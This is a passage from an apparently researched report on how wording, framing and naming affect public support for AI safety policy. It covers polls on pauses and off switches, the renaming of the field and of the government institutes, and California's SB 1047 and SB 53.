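| Brodeur and colleagues | Negative environmental text or none | 2,142 across all groups | Support for environmental regulation | +5.4 | 3% |
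| FrameWorks Institute | "Echo" text with a claim about power, or no text | 3,379 across all groups | Agreement that biased AI causes harm | +6.5% | Not comparable |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Headlines on existential risk | 10,800 across three experiments | Concern about present harms | No reduction | Not comparable |

These results suggest that small changes in vocabulary have little effect on people's opinions, and that new facts and arguments have more. Hou and colleagues provide the best evidence because they tested both in one experiment. They changed the vocabulary throughout several pages, so too little exposure can't explain why the new words didn't change opinions.

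But the pattern has exceptions in both directions. Langer and colleagues found one of the largest differences in the table by changing only a name. Their participants had little other information, whereas Hou and colleagues' participants had several pages about the technology. Names probably matter most when people know nothing else, although a short description didn't eliminate their effect in Boersma's experiments.

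New content doesn't always have much effect either. Bingaman and colleagues tested an alarming sentence that raised the possibility of human extinction, and it had no detectable effect compared with saying nothing. Perhaps a single sentence is too short, or people had already heard the idea in films. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, a text that greatly changed what people believed about AI and the environment barely changed their support for regulation. The size of an effect therefore also depends on how closely the question matches what people have just read, so a message that persuades people that AI is dangerous may do much less to persuade them that a particular law is the right response.

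None of these experiments varied the word "alignment" or the name of any alignment method. GovAI's survey included value alignment among 13 problems that AI might cause, and respondents gave it a 60% chance on average of affecting large numbers of Americans, but the survey didn't compare that term with another. Langer and colleagues' first experiment is the closest parallel, because "alignment" is a technical term that many people would have to interpret without an explanation. The experiment suggests that a different name could change what people imagine alignment work to be, but it didn't measure support.

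## Surveys of AI safety proposals under different wordings

Most experiments on AI vocabulary measured opinions of AI itself rather than of any law. Pollsters have asked about particular safety measures since 2023, but they rarely assign respondents different wordings at random. YouGov used random assignment in April 2023, and its test of a six-month pause is still the cleanest comparison of wordings for an AI safety proposal.

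### One pause, three wordings

YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults on 3 April 2023 about pausing the development of large AI systems, and 69% supported a pause while 13% opposed it. More than 1,000 technology leaders had just signed an open letter calling for one. The question mentioned the letter and its signatories' fear of "profound risks to society and humanity" but gave no argument against a pause.

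Some readers thought the question might have skewed the answers, so YouGov ran a split-ballot experiment later that week. It divided 1,000 adult citizens among three versions, each asking whether they would "support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development".

| What came before the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 22% |
| The letter and its warning | 61% | 19% |
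| The letter, then critics who said it overstated the risks and threatened valuable research | 60% | 20% |

YouGov concluded that the wording had little effect. But only about 333 people saw each version, so the margin of error for a difference between two versions is about 7.5 points. Mentioning the letter could have raised support by as much as 11 points or lowered it by as much as 3. The experiment rules out an effect anywhere near as large as the gap between "welfare" and "assistance to the poor", but not one large enough to decide a close vote.

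The question in the second row used the same wording as the one from 3 April, but support was eight points lower. That gap is larger than any difference between the three versions, and too large to be explained by chance. Support may have fallen because news of the letter had faded. The second poll also sampled citizens instead of all adults, and asked about human extinction before asking about a pause. If support can differ by eight points within about a week when the wording is the same, a similar gap between two polls with different wording is weak evidence that the wording affected support.

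YouGov varied the arguments but used the word "pause" in every version, so the experiment can't show how people would have responded to "moratorium" or "ban".

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, also tested two versions of a question in 2023. According to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 72% of Americans preferred to slow AI development in both. The share who preferred to speed it up was 8% in the short version and 15% in the more detailed one. The extra detail may have persuaded some undecided people to favour speeding up without changing the mind of anyone who wanted to slow down.

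### The answers on offer

The case for a pause no longer depends on that letter, and Americans have become more worried about AI since then. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five recent American surveys to see how much the results depend on the question. All five found more negative views than positive ones, but the gap varied greatly.

Much of the variation comes from whether people can choose a middle answer. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 9% were more excited, 52% more concerned and 37% equally both. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a September survey that offered no middle answer when it asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in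 people's day-to-day lives, and 34% said more good and 53% more harm.

The lack of a middle answer probably doesn't explain the whole difference. For Pew's 9% to reach 34%, about two-thirds of its middle group would have to lean positive, although those who took a side were negative by more than five to one. The questions also set different standards, since someone can expect AI to do a little more good than harm without being excited about it.

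Pew's question is better for tracking change, because its answer options have stayed the same since 2021. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in November 2021, 38% in December 2022 and 52% by August 2023, and has stayed between 50 and 52% since. In 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and included a short definition. It had dropped both by December 2022, when the result was almost identical, so that change of wording can't explain the large rise in 2023.

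Gallup (2026), by contrast, reports that attitudes improved for two years and then became less positive in 2026. Pew's figures moved the same way, but by only two points.

In polls about the speed of AI development, "unsure" answers can create an apparent trend. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 49% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and 19% were uncertain. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a September 2026 AP-NORC poll in which 64% said "too fast" and almost everybody gave an opinion. Among people who expressed a view, the share rose from 60% to 65%, so most of the apparent 15-point rise may be due to fewer people saying they were unsure.

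Roser included only surveys that recruit people at random and excluded online panels that anyone can join. As an extreme example of the difference, he cites a poll from an open panel in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew found 3% when it asked a random sample the same question. Careless answers distort small percentages most, so they are unlikely to have produced an 80% majority. But they matter here because much of the polling on particular AI safety measures, including YouGov's and AIPI's, uses open online panels.

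### Slowing, stopping, testing and switching off

Advocates of regulation paid for several of the most detailed polls. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey for the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that published the 2023 letter calling for an AI pause. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full questions and answers from a June 2026 online survey of likely voters. The table compares some of their results with Quinnipiac's.

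| Poll | Sample | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | American adults | Four options for the pace of development, including to stop until safety can be evaluated and to slow down | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| Same | Same | Requiring independent safety standards, even if they slow development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | 2,000 American adults | An immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds support |
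| AIPI, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems" | 86% agree, 6% disagree |
| Same | Same | No systems smarter than humans until companies show they can control them | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| Same | Same | A bill requiring companies to test the most powerful systems before release, with arguments on both sides | 71% support, 13% oppose |
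| Same | Same | Tests by government experts before release, with arguments on both sides | 59% support, 23% oppose |
| Same | Same | A temporary ban on more powerful systems, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| Same | Same | The same ban, or "regulatory guardrails" | 21% ban, 66% guardrails |

These surveys can't isolate the effect of wording, because the three organizations polled different people at different times, and their questions differed in both policy and wording. The higher support for an off switch (86%) than for testing (71%) therefore doesn't establish that an off switch is more popular.

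The last two rows are the most instructive because the same voters answered both questions. Support for the ban was 63% when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when the alternative was mandatory safety measures, although the description of the ban hardly changed. A campaigner could truthfully report that voters prefer a ban to no regulation by almost four to one, and an opponent could report that they reject a ban by three to one. The answers are consistent, since most voters seem to like mandatory safety measures best, then a ban, and no regulation least, but neither result shows that order on its own.

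AIPI's statements about control and the off switch drew 82 to 86% agreement, while the policies it presented with arguments on both sides drew 55 to 71% support. The counterarguments may not explain this gap. In YouGov's experiment, adding critics lowered support by only one point, although a drop of about eight points would also have been within the margin of error. AIPI's statements also name a goal without saying who would enforce it or what it would cost. And people tend to agree with statements when an interviewer asks whether they agree or disagree, whatever the subject.

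Only one of the two questions about testing divided the parties. A bill that would make companies run tests was supported by 72% of both Democrats and Republicans, while 65% of Republicans but only 56% of Democrats supported tests by government experts. Democrats may have been reluctant to give President Trump's administration more influence over AI companies. If so, who would carry out the measure matters more to them than its name.

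In response to Quinnipiac's question about pace, 77% said they would slow or stop AI development, including 30% who would stop it. People who want to show demand for action can cite the first figure, and opponents of a pause can cite the second. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) took the second approach that month, with a headline that Americans "want to slow development but not stop it". A poll that asks only whether people support a pause doesn't separate those who want one from those who would settle for slower development.

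### "Expert-level" and "Superhuman" AI

Bryson Gillette asked people about two kinds of advanced AI. The researchers defined "Expert-level AI" as autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and "Superhuman AI" as systems that far exceed the best human performance at nearly all mental tasks. They classed people as "not bought in" if they thought developers should never build the technology, or should do so only after confirming that it was safe and controllable. By this measure, 57% were not bought in on Expert-level AI and 64% were not bought in on Superhuman AI.

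That seven-point gap isn't a naming effect, because the two definitions describe different systems, and people had good reason to be more cautious about Superhuman AI whatever its name. Everyone also answered about Expert-level AI first, and the second definition added that many researchers expect the step from Expert-level to Superhuman AI to take months or even weeks.

Respondents to the survey rated each approach separately and could support several, so the results are a less precise measure of which policies people would support than they appear. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and an even larger share supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both. Agreeing with an item on such a list may mean only that a person finds it acceptable.

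The sponsor's public claims went further. Future of Life Institute (2025) highlighted the 64% and reported that only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The institute's press release quoted its president, Max Tegmark, as saying that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", which counts everyone outside the 5% as an opponent. But the survey put 16% of adults in its "bought in" group for Superhuman AI, who would let companies develop it through normal business processes or as fast as possible, and another 16% in between. The 64% also combines two positions. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI and 34% wanted proof of safety first, so a permanent ban would satisfy only the 30%.

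### Safety against China

People may say yes to a safety rule because the question doesn't mention what they would have to give up. Opponents of strict rules in the United States usually warn that China would take the lead in AI. Change Research, an American polling company, asked 2,702 registered voters about this trade-off in April 2026. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. Republicans were less supportive, but more of them chose stricter rules than opposed them.

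Voters still care about China. In a March 2025 survey by the same company, a majority supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's progress. When AIPI asked people to choose between keeping powerful AI from America's enemies to preserve the country's strategic advantage and protecting developers' freedom to innovate, 71% chose the first. The argument about China can therefore raise support for some safety measures, such as security requirements for AI companies, and lower it for others, such as a pause.

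In a Fox News poll reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), eight in ten registered voters favoured a careful approach that managed potential risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. "Careful" is a flattering word, and the question didn't say that being careful would mean America losing its lead, so the result doesn't show that eight in ten voters would accept that loss.

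Polls on international AI agreements can find either a comfortable lead for cooperation or a near tie within a few weeks, depending on the wording. AIPI found 55% support and 26% opposition for working with other countries on shared safety standards, after giving arguments on both sides. But registered voters split 51 to 49 when Fox News (2026) asked whether the United States should coordinate with other countries or act independently. Six in ten Republicans preferred to act alone in the Fox poll, while Republicans in AIPI's survey supported shared standards by 49 to 33%. The Fox question offered them an attractive alternative, "independently", whereas AIPI asked only whether people supported cooperation and let them say they were not sure, as 19% did.

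### An experiment on the contents of a law

Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg varied the features of a regulation at random, so their results do show what caused people's choices. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. It was a conjoint experiment, which worked as follows:

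1. Participants read a balanced account of the benefits and risks of AI in the workplace, policing or warfare.
2. They saw two hypothetical proposals side by side. Each proposal put either innovation or safety first, gave authority to either governments or technology companies, and worked at either the national or the international level.
3. They chose one proposal and rated both on a seven-point scale.
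4. The researchers calculated how often people chose proposals with each feature, averaging over all the other features.

Proposals that put safety first did better by 12 percentage points, which means that people chose them about 56% of the time and chose proposals that put innovation first about 44% of the time. This understates the preference, because some pairs had the same objective and safety could neither win nor lose them. If the researchers assigned the features independently, that was true of half the pairs. The share $p$ who chose safety when the two proposals differed would then be

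$$0.56=\tfrac{1}{2}(0.50)+\tfrac{1}{2}p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=0.62$$

Participants clearly but not overwhelmingly preferred safety. The preferences for public authority and international regulation were each only about a quarter as strong, and neither held in every country. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by companies. Chinese participants preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, which fits the near tie in the Fox poll. Participants in all seven countries leaned towards safety, but the preference was not statistically significant in China (p = 0.072).

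Even the less popular features had average ratings above the midpoint of the scale. So people found most kinds of AI regulation acceptable but differed over which they liked best, as AIPI's voters did with bans and guardrails. Political ideology made no difference to these preferences, but people who thought AI was riskier or less predictable, or who expected it to affect them personally, favoured safety more strongly.

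Lundgren and Tallberg tested the contents of a proposal, not its name. "Safety" is an attractive word, so the experiment can't show how much of the 12 points came from the word itself and how much from what people thought a safety law would do. Repeating the experiment with "precaution" or "restrictions" in place of "safety" would help separate the two.

### Messages that compare risks and messages that name a culprit

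Some campaigners who work on bias and privacy regard talk of catastrophe as a distraction. In early 2025 Rethink Priorities, a research organization, tested whether the public shares that view. About 2,800 American adults rated several statements from −3 to +3. Half saw a statement expressing concern about problems such as biased algorithms and loss of privacy. The other half saw a version that also said these problems deserved more attention than speculative dangers.

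Agreement averaged 1.4 for the plain statement and 1.0 for the one that made the comparison. People who agreed with either version also tended to agree that AI poses a severe danger. Average agreement with that claim was 1.2 among everyone who saw the statements. Rethink Priorities concluded that the public worries about both kinds of risk. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines also suggest this.

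Some of the 0.4-point difference may arise because the second statement makes two claims, and anyone who rejects either one has a reason to rate it lower. Still, dismissing other people's fears did not, on average, help an advocate of privacy rules.

*UK Compass* reports a British survey that Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights ran in December 2025, with about 2,900 adults and extra interviews in marginal constituencies. The left-wing Greens and the right-wing Reform UK have both been taking voters from Labour, and few messages appeal to supporters of both. According to the report, presenting AI regulation as a way to rein in billionaire tech power was the only frame tested that appealed to both Green and Reform supporters. Even among Reform voters, a majority preferred it to a pro-business alternative.

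This is evidence of broad appeal, but it covers only the frames the researchers wrote. Choosing the anti-billionaire frame over one rival also doesn't show that the frame increased anyone's support for regulation. Support may have had little room to grow, since 85% of the whole sample already wanted stronger laws to make AI safe. The frame is also a claim about who holds power, so agreement may reflect resentment of the rich more than views on AI. In the same survey, 68% expected AI to benefit mainly the wealthiest households and corporations.

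The researchers also played five policy messages while people turned a dial to rate how persuasive each moment was. The best messages named somebody responsible, a definite consequence and a remedy. Cobb similarly found that specific claims about nanotechnology persuaded people more than general ones. Hopeful messages without a plan did well while people were listening but badly once they had time to reflect. A poll taken immediately after a message ends could therefore misidentify the most persuasive message.

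*UK Compass* is less careful about trends. It presents its 85% as the continuation of a rise in support for regulation from 62% in 2023 to 72% in 2024–25, but those two earlier figures come from another survey that asked a different question. The rise from 62 to 72% is good evidence of growing support, but the further rise to 85% may be partly or wholly due to the change of question.

### Extinction or jobs

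The sharpest dispute about messages is whether campaigners should talk about human extinction at all. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue against it, at least when campaigners want ordinary people to act, for three psychological reasons. Reminders of death make people defensive. Few people have a feel for exponential growth, so a rapid jump from useful software to uncontrollable machines seems unreal. And people take more interest in dangers they can relate to their own lives, such as a child becoming attached to a chatbot or the loss of a job, but nobody can relate to an AI takeover in that way.

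In October 2025, 1,063 Americans took a survey comparing 18 messages about AI, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Jobs ranked first and children also did well, while existential risk had the lowest average score. Existential risk ranked last or second-to-last in most groups, but fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

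This method ranks messages well, but it can't show whether any of them works. One theme has to come last even if all six would persuade people to sign a petition, and the top theme might persuade nobody. The survey also didn't give participants anything to sign. Each theme had only three messages, so a single one could change its average a lot. One unpopular message pulled the average for mental health well below zero, and without it people picked that theme as best and worst about equally often. In the focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs, the winning theme, but they often thought it was up to them to retrain and seldom saw a reason for political action.

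Differences in wording may explain part of the apparent rise in concern about AI between 2023 and 2026. In two YouGov polls from April 2023, 46% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and 73% were at least somewhat concerned (38% very, 35% somewhat). Concern has probably grown, but not necessarily by 27 points, because a threat to survival is less extreme than the end of the human race, and "could potentially" makes it easier to agree.

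Asking about a particular catastrophe can raise the share of people who say they are concerned. In YouGov's second 2023 poll, 43% of people were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race when asked before any causes were mentioned. After the poll listed causes, 66% were concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons, although anyone worried about that should logically also worry about extinction in general. Some of Quinnipiac's 73% may likewise have been thinking about the threat for the first time.

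Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that people are concerned, citing earlier polls in which around 60% worried about losing control of AI. Their claim is about salience, and in their own June 2025 survey of five countries, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. That is compatible with people expressing high concern when asked about AI directly. Refuting the claim would require evidence that fear of catastrophe changes what people do or what they prioritize.

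The evidence on priorities is mixed. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, about the same share as for protecting workers. If people cared little about distant dangers, human control should have scored lower than protecting workers. But respondents could call every goal important, whereas the message test made people choose. When Quinnipiac made people choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents doing harm by themselves.

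The wording may also explain part of the contradiction. "Keeping AI under human control" describes something a government could try to do, and it doesn't mention death. It may refer to the same danger without provoking the defensive reaction that Trippenbach and colleagues expect from talk of extinction. Nobody has tested this directly, though a split-ballot experiment could do so cheaply. The test by Trippenbach and colleagues is also more than a year old. Ortutay and Sanders describe the loss of human control as a danger that has moved from science fiction to a pressing concern, with leaders of AI companies calling for a slowdown.

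### Concern and votes

None of these polls shows that concern about AI safety has changed votes. In June 2026, 74% of AIPI's respondents predicted that AI would become a more important political issue, but this does not show how they would vote. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, yet few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. Voters who want stricter rules but see no difference between the parties have little reason to choose between them on this issue.

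*UK Compass* claims that anxiety about AI is "reshaping the electoral map" in Britain. Its evidence is that people who were leaving Labour worried more about AI than those who stayed. But the people leaving may also have been unhappier about the economy or less trusting of government in general, and either could have caused both the worry and the switch. The report concedes elsewhere that AI is not the only cause. To isolate the effect of anxiety about AI, researchers would need to follow the same voters over time, or compare candidates who differ only in their position on AI.

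Data centres come closest to the kind of issue that Trippenbach and colleagues recommend, because people can see them being built. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres had become prominent in major American election races by October 2026. In AIPI's survey, 57% preferred having no new data centres in their community to allowing them with no regulation of AI, while 21% would allow them. When the data centres were combined with AI guardrails, 47% accepted them and 38% still preferred none. Some voters could therefore use a dispute over a data centre to demand AI safety rules. Others would oppose the data centre whatever the rules were, and election results would not distinguish between the two groups.

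## Changes of name in AI safety and AI policy

AI safety researchers have renamed their field more than once since 2001, partly to make it respectable. More recently, governments have removed the word "safety" from the names of institutes and summits.

### From "Friendly AI" to "AI alignment"

"Friendly AI" is the oldest of the field's names. It appeared in May 2001 in *What is Friendly AI?*, an introductory article on the futurist website KurzweilAI. A month later, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined it as "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explained that the term referred to how a system behaves and that engineers need not copy human friendship to achieve it, though people who knew only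 the name would probably have assumed otherwise.

In *Artificial intelligence safety engineering*, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argued against "machine ethics", the attempt to build machines that make moral decisions. He wanted a term from engineering and proposed "safety engineering" as the name for a new research programme, which would develop systems able to prove they are safe, even while improving themselves. In an interview with MIRI, he explained that the two approaches differ in how engineers design the system.

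The term "alignment" came into use in the autumn of 2014. MIRI's draft research agenda used "Friendly AI" on 23 October and "aligned AI" by 20 November, according to a MIRI contributor to the forum discussion *When was the term AI alignment coined?*. Between those dates, Stuart Russell called for AI that was "provably aligned with human values" in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook, so the phrase had the backing of a respected researcher. The contributor recalls that Russell suggested the word to MIRI, which shortened "value alignment" to "alignment" so that people wouldn't think the whole task was teaching a machine human values. But when another contributor asked Russell in person, he said he had not named the problem.

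*[Resolved] Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety?* traces how the word "alignment" spread over several years. Paul Christiano, a leading researcher who had preferred "AI control", renamed his blog "AI Alignment" sometime between 2016 and 2018. A newsletter and a research forum put "alignment" in their titles in 2018, and Wikipedia's editors adopted the word in April 2020.

Meanwhile "AI safety" had become the broader term. *Alignment and safety, part one*, by a founding research director of Britain's AI Safety Institute, describes its adoption around 2015 as an effort to make work on human extinction look legitimate by grouping it with ordinary problems such as self-driving car crashes. The effort partly succeeded, but the wider meaning diluted the term, and some researchers began saying "existential safety" to recover the original meaning. The essay quotes a colleague who recently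 said, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and suggests that the same person might have said the reverse five years earlier.

So a different name is now respectable, though the names themselves may not have caused the change. The same writer's *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* gives a better explanation for the rise of "alignment". OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could translate or summarize text, but only if the user found a clever way to prompt it, because its developers had trained it only to predict the next word. Techniques from alignment research made such models follow instructions. Researchers who had dismissed the alignment problem then encountered it in their own products and would have had to take it seriously under any name.

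Popularity also made the term "alignment" ambiguous. A company that calls its model aligned may mean that the model usually does what users ask, or that it shares their values closely enough to act without supervision. The claim also doesn't specify how anyone checked. The essay notes that all these confusions make AI seem safer than it is. *Don't Call It AI Alignment* proposes going back to "AI safety" for the field and "AI control" for the technical problem. Neither source tested what the public takes "aligned" to mean, so false reassurance is a plausible but unmeasured risk.

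### "Ethics" and "alignment" as rival camps

By 2023 people could also tell from the names which side a researcher was on. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the two stereotypes, which hardened after the open letter calling for a six-month pause. In the caricature, "ethics" people care about bias, inequality and the treatment of workers, which they regard as social problems, while "alignment" people care about extinction, which they regard as a technical problem.

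None of the labels fits well. Some of the best-known moral philosophers working on AI focus on the distant future, so "ethics" is a poor name for the camp that doesn't. Using "safety" only for extinction implies that people harmed by a biased system have no safety problem. "Near-term" sounds short-sighted, and "alignment" can understate serious harm.

Besides arguing over words, the camps disagree about how likely uncontrollable AI is, and they compete for money and attention. Some researchers who warned about biased algorithms lost their jobs at companies that now spend heavily on alignment. The labels probably worsened the conflict by making it easy to assign people to a side, though the evidence is anecdotal. The public doesn't seem to share the division, since Rethink Priorities found that people who worry about bias and privacy tend to worry about severe dangers too.

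One proposed remedy is to widen the term again. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that "AI safety" should cover every effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on misinformation and privacy, and that people should judge each effort on its merits. That would be fairer to the "ethics" camp, but a broad term has political drawbacks. *Alignment and safety, part one* reports that the Trump administration and parts of the industry conflated "AI safety" with "wokeness" and used this to dismiss concerns about unemployment and extinction. Early safety work on chatbots had concentrated on racial and gender bias, which made the two easier to conflate. If that account is right, the term's breadth, which had made it respectable in 2015, left it open to political attack ten years later.

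### Advice on how to talk to developers

Some advocates have focused more on the people who build AI than on voters. Seth Baum's *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (2017) distinguishes extrinsic measures, such as laws and financial incentives, from intrinsic ones, which make developers want to build beneficial systems. The two interact. For example, dog owners mostly obey laws about cleaning up after their dogs because they accept the rule, even though police rarely enforce it. A ban on burning the American flag, however, might lead to more burning by turning the act into a protest.

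Baum suggests four ways to change what developers want: social norms within the profession, messengers whom developers respect, messages that make beneficial AI appealing, and stigma against AI that isn't beneficial. There was little research on AI developers at the time, so he drew on research about other subjects, such as environmental protection. The flag example also gives a reason to doubt the advice about stigma, because developers may defend their work more fiercely if outsiders stigmatize it, as some chemists did when they distanced themselves from "grey goo".

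The forum essay *Reframing the AI Risk*, written before the release of ChatGPT, argues that AI professionals ignored the danger partly because talk of superintelligent machines escaping confinement sounded like science fiction, and that being seen to take it seriously damaged careers. The essay recommends avoiding "intelligence", "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and other words that suggest an agent with a will of its own. Advocates would instead describe AI as software and argue that nobody would put a program in charge of a power grid if engineers had never inspected its code and couldn't fix its bugs. The same reasoning supports research into how AI models work. Once that argument was respectable, advocates could move on to discussing systems that behave like agents.

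The essay cites Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem as evidence that framing works. But that experiment compared two descriptions of the same outcomes, whereas "software with bugs" and "an agent that resists control" stress different things and call for different remedies. Commenters on the essay similarly objected that engineers write ordinary programs line by line but train AI models by a process they don't fully understand, so "bug" wrongly implies that they know what they want and have made a mistake. Another commenter predicted that machine-learning researchers would see through the new vocabulary and accuse its users of sneaking in euphemisms. The same commenter noted that leading companies were already using "AGI" openly, so the stigma might fade by itself.

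That last prediction has held up well, since national polls now routinely cover the loss of human control. Hou and colleagues' experiment also counts against the proposal, because replacing human-like verbs with mechanical ones barely changed readers' opinions. But the participants were members of the public, and the essay was about professionals with reputations to protect. Nobody has run this kind of test on them.

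### Two institutes lose the word "safety"

The British body began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and the AI Safety Institute in November. In February 2025 the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a fourth name, the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, presented it at a security conference in Munich.

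Kyle gave the same reason there and in a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later. Kyle (2025) wrote that the name "better reflects" the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He also promised that the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, who stayed on as chair, said the institute had concentrated on security from the start.

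Yet the same press release announced a criminal misuse team, set up with the Home Office, and stated that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The remit the government gave it in 2023 had ranged from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* calls the change a significant departure from the original mandate. The stated mandate did narrow, but most of the technical work seems to have continued. In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, so the word "security" in its new name did not mean it had given up on misaligned AI.

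The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced in June that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By then, President Trump had already revoked the Biden administration's main AI order, on his first day in office in January, and the institute's director had left in February. In March, *Wired* reported that the institute's new instructions to its research partners omitted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness".

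Lutnick's reason was that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". But the new centre's tasks are largely about national security. It tests American models, under voluntary agreements, for dangers involving cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. The old institute had already signed such agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. Other tasks, such as looking for hidden flaws in rival countries' AI systems and opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology, fit the new aims better.

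Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao's *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities, not semantics* (2025) described a turn from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and global competition. The task list supports MacKenzie on testing and Carvao on almost everything else. The new name can't have caused the changes of the previous winter, but it may have helped the institute survive. An administration hostile to "safety" might have closed an office with that word in its title. Advocates of testing had reason to accept a new title if it kept the testers employed, though no public document shows that anyone made such a deal.

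### Summit titles

Only the first of the four international AI summits had "safety" in its name. Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The next was the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where the hosts added innovation and inclusion to the agenda. France held the AI Action Summit in February 2025, and India held the AI Impact Summit in February 2026.

Each host also changed the programme. In Paris, delegates discussed jobs, culture and AI in the public interest as well as risk. The broader title reflected this wider agenda, which was bound to leave less time for some subjects. But the expert assessment that governments commissioned at Bletchley is still called the *International AI Safety Report*.

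The United States and the United Kingdom signed the declaration at Bletchley but refused to sign the one in Paris, where the summit's title had replaced "safety" with "action". If the word "safety" had put governments off, the new title should have made agreement easier. The American vice-president, JD Vance, even contrasted his subject with the old title, telling the Paris audience that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety. But Washington had changed governments between the two meetings, and British officials objected that the Paris text was vague about global governance and didn't adequately address national security. The refusals can't show that "action" was a worse name, only that it didn't overcome these objections.

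### SB 1047, SB 53 and the "kill switch"

Two California bills offer a closer comparison because State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both on the same subject and both went to Governor Gavin Newsom. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later.

| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act |
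| Safety plan | Developer must write, publish and follow one | Large developers must do the same |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
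| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, and more for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 53's title has "transparency" where SB 1047's had "safe and secure", which accurately reflects the change in content. SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose what they do about risk, whereas SB 1047 would also have specified what they must be able to do and when they must not release a model. Companies therefore had good reason to prefer SB 53 whatever its title, and Anthropic endorsed it after giving SB 1047 only qualified support.

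The argument over the "kill switch" was more purely about words. SB 1047 used the term "full shutdown". Opponents called this a kill switch and warned that it would destroy open-source AI, because nobody would build on a model that its original developer could turn off at any time. In June 2024 Wiener amended the bill so that the shutdown requirement covered only copies under the developer's control, not copies that others had downloaded. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li still used the nickname in an article against the bill that August.

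The phrase "kill switch" had a basis in the bill, which did require a way to stop the model, but it made it easy to imagine a power over other people's computers that the bill no longer contained. There is little sign that the phrase decided the outcome. Newsom said he vetoed the bill because a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. The phrase isn't always a liability, either. Voters strongly favour a guaranteed "off switch" in polls, and by 2026 members of Congress had put the harsher term in the title of their own bill, the AI Kill Switch Act.

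### "Voluntary framework" or "de facto licensing"

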